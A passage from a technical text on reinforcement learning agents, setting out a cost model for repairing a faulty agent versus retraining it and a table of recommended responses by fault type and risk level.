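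If the old agent's data is gone, its policy can collect more, as in WSRL, a later method by Zhou and colleagues. The student needs the same tests as any other new version, wherever its data came from.

### When to repair and when to restart

The cost of a fresh run determines how promising a repair has to be. Let $F$ be the cost of a fresh run, $r$ the cost of trying and testing a repair, and $p$ the chance that the repair works. If the engineer restarts after a failed repair, trying the repair first costs $r+(1-p)F$ on average. This is less than $F$ when

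$$r<pF.$$

If a fresh run takes 150 PFlops/s-days of compute, as Rerun did, a repair that takes 10 is worth trying if it has more than a 1 in 15 chance of success. If a fresh run takes only 12, the chance has to be above 83 percent. Both thresholds assume that the fresh run would succeed, which is reasonable only if the engineer has found and removed the cause of the fault.

The possible harm from a missed fault can change the answer. Suppose a repair has a 50 percent chance of working, so trying it first saves $0.5\times150-10=65$ on average. If it is also 1 percentage point more likely than a fresh run to leave a dangerous fault that the tests miss, the repair is worthwhile only if the harm from such a fault is less than 6,500 in the same units. Engineers can rarely estimate these probabilities well, but the calculation shows why a repair that saves resources on average can be a bad choice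 for a robot that works near people.

The table below combines these costs with the evidence on each type of repair. It is a starting point, since no experiment has compared all of these choices on the same agent. A fresh run counts as cheap if it costs about as much as one or two repair attempts, including their tests.

| Fault | If a fresh run is cheap | If a fresh run is expensive | If failure could cause serious harm |
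|---|---|---|---|
| One value estimate is wrong | Retrain the estimate, and restart if that fails | Retrain the estimate, then let all the outputs learn again | Keep the agent out of the affected states until it passes the tests |
| A reward component taught a bad habit | Restart without the component | Return to a version from before the habit, or remove the component and train further | Withdraw the agent now, and test for the habit again after later training |
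| An input is misleading | Restart without the input | Train a network without the input to imitate the old agent where it acts well | Test the new agent in situations where the old input would mislead it |
| The network no longer learns | Restart with a newer design | Reset the last layers of an off-policy agent, or train a new network to imitate an on-policy one | Change a copy, and keep using the old agent only if it is safe |
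| The old design limits performance | Restart with the new design | Start the new design from the old policy and data | Check whether the old agent's dangerous habits have carried over |
| The cause is unknown | Diagnose the fault first, because a fresh run may repeat it | Return to the last good version and diagnose the fault | Withdraw the agent until the cause is known |
| The repaired agent exceeds a rollback limit | Roll back, then restart | Roll back, then try a smaller change | Roll back at once, or withdraw the agent if the old version is dangerous too |
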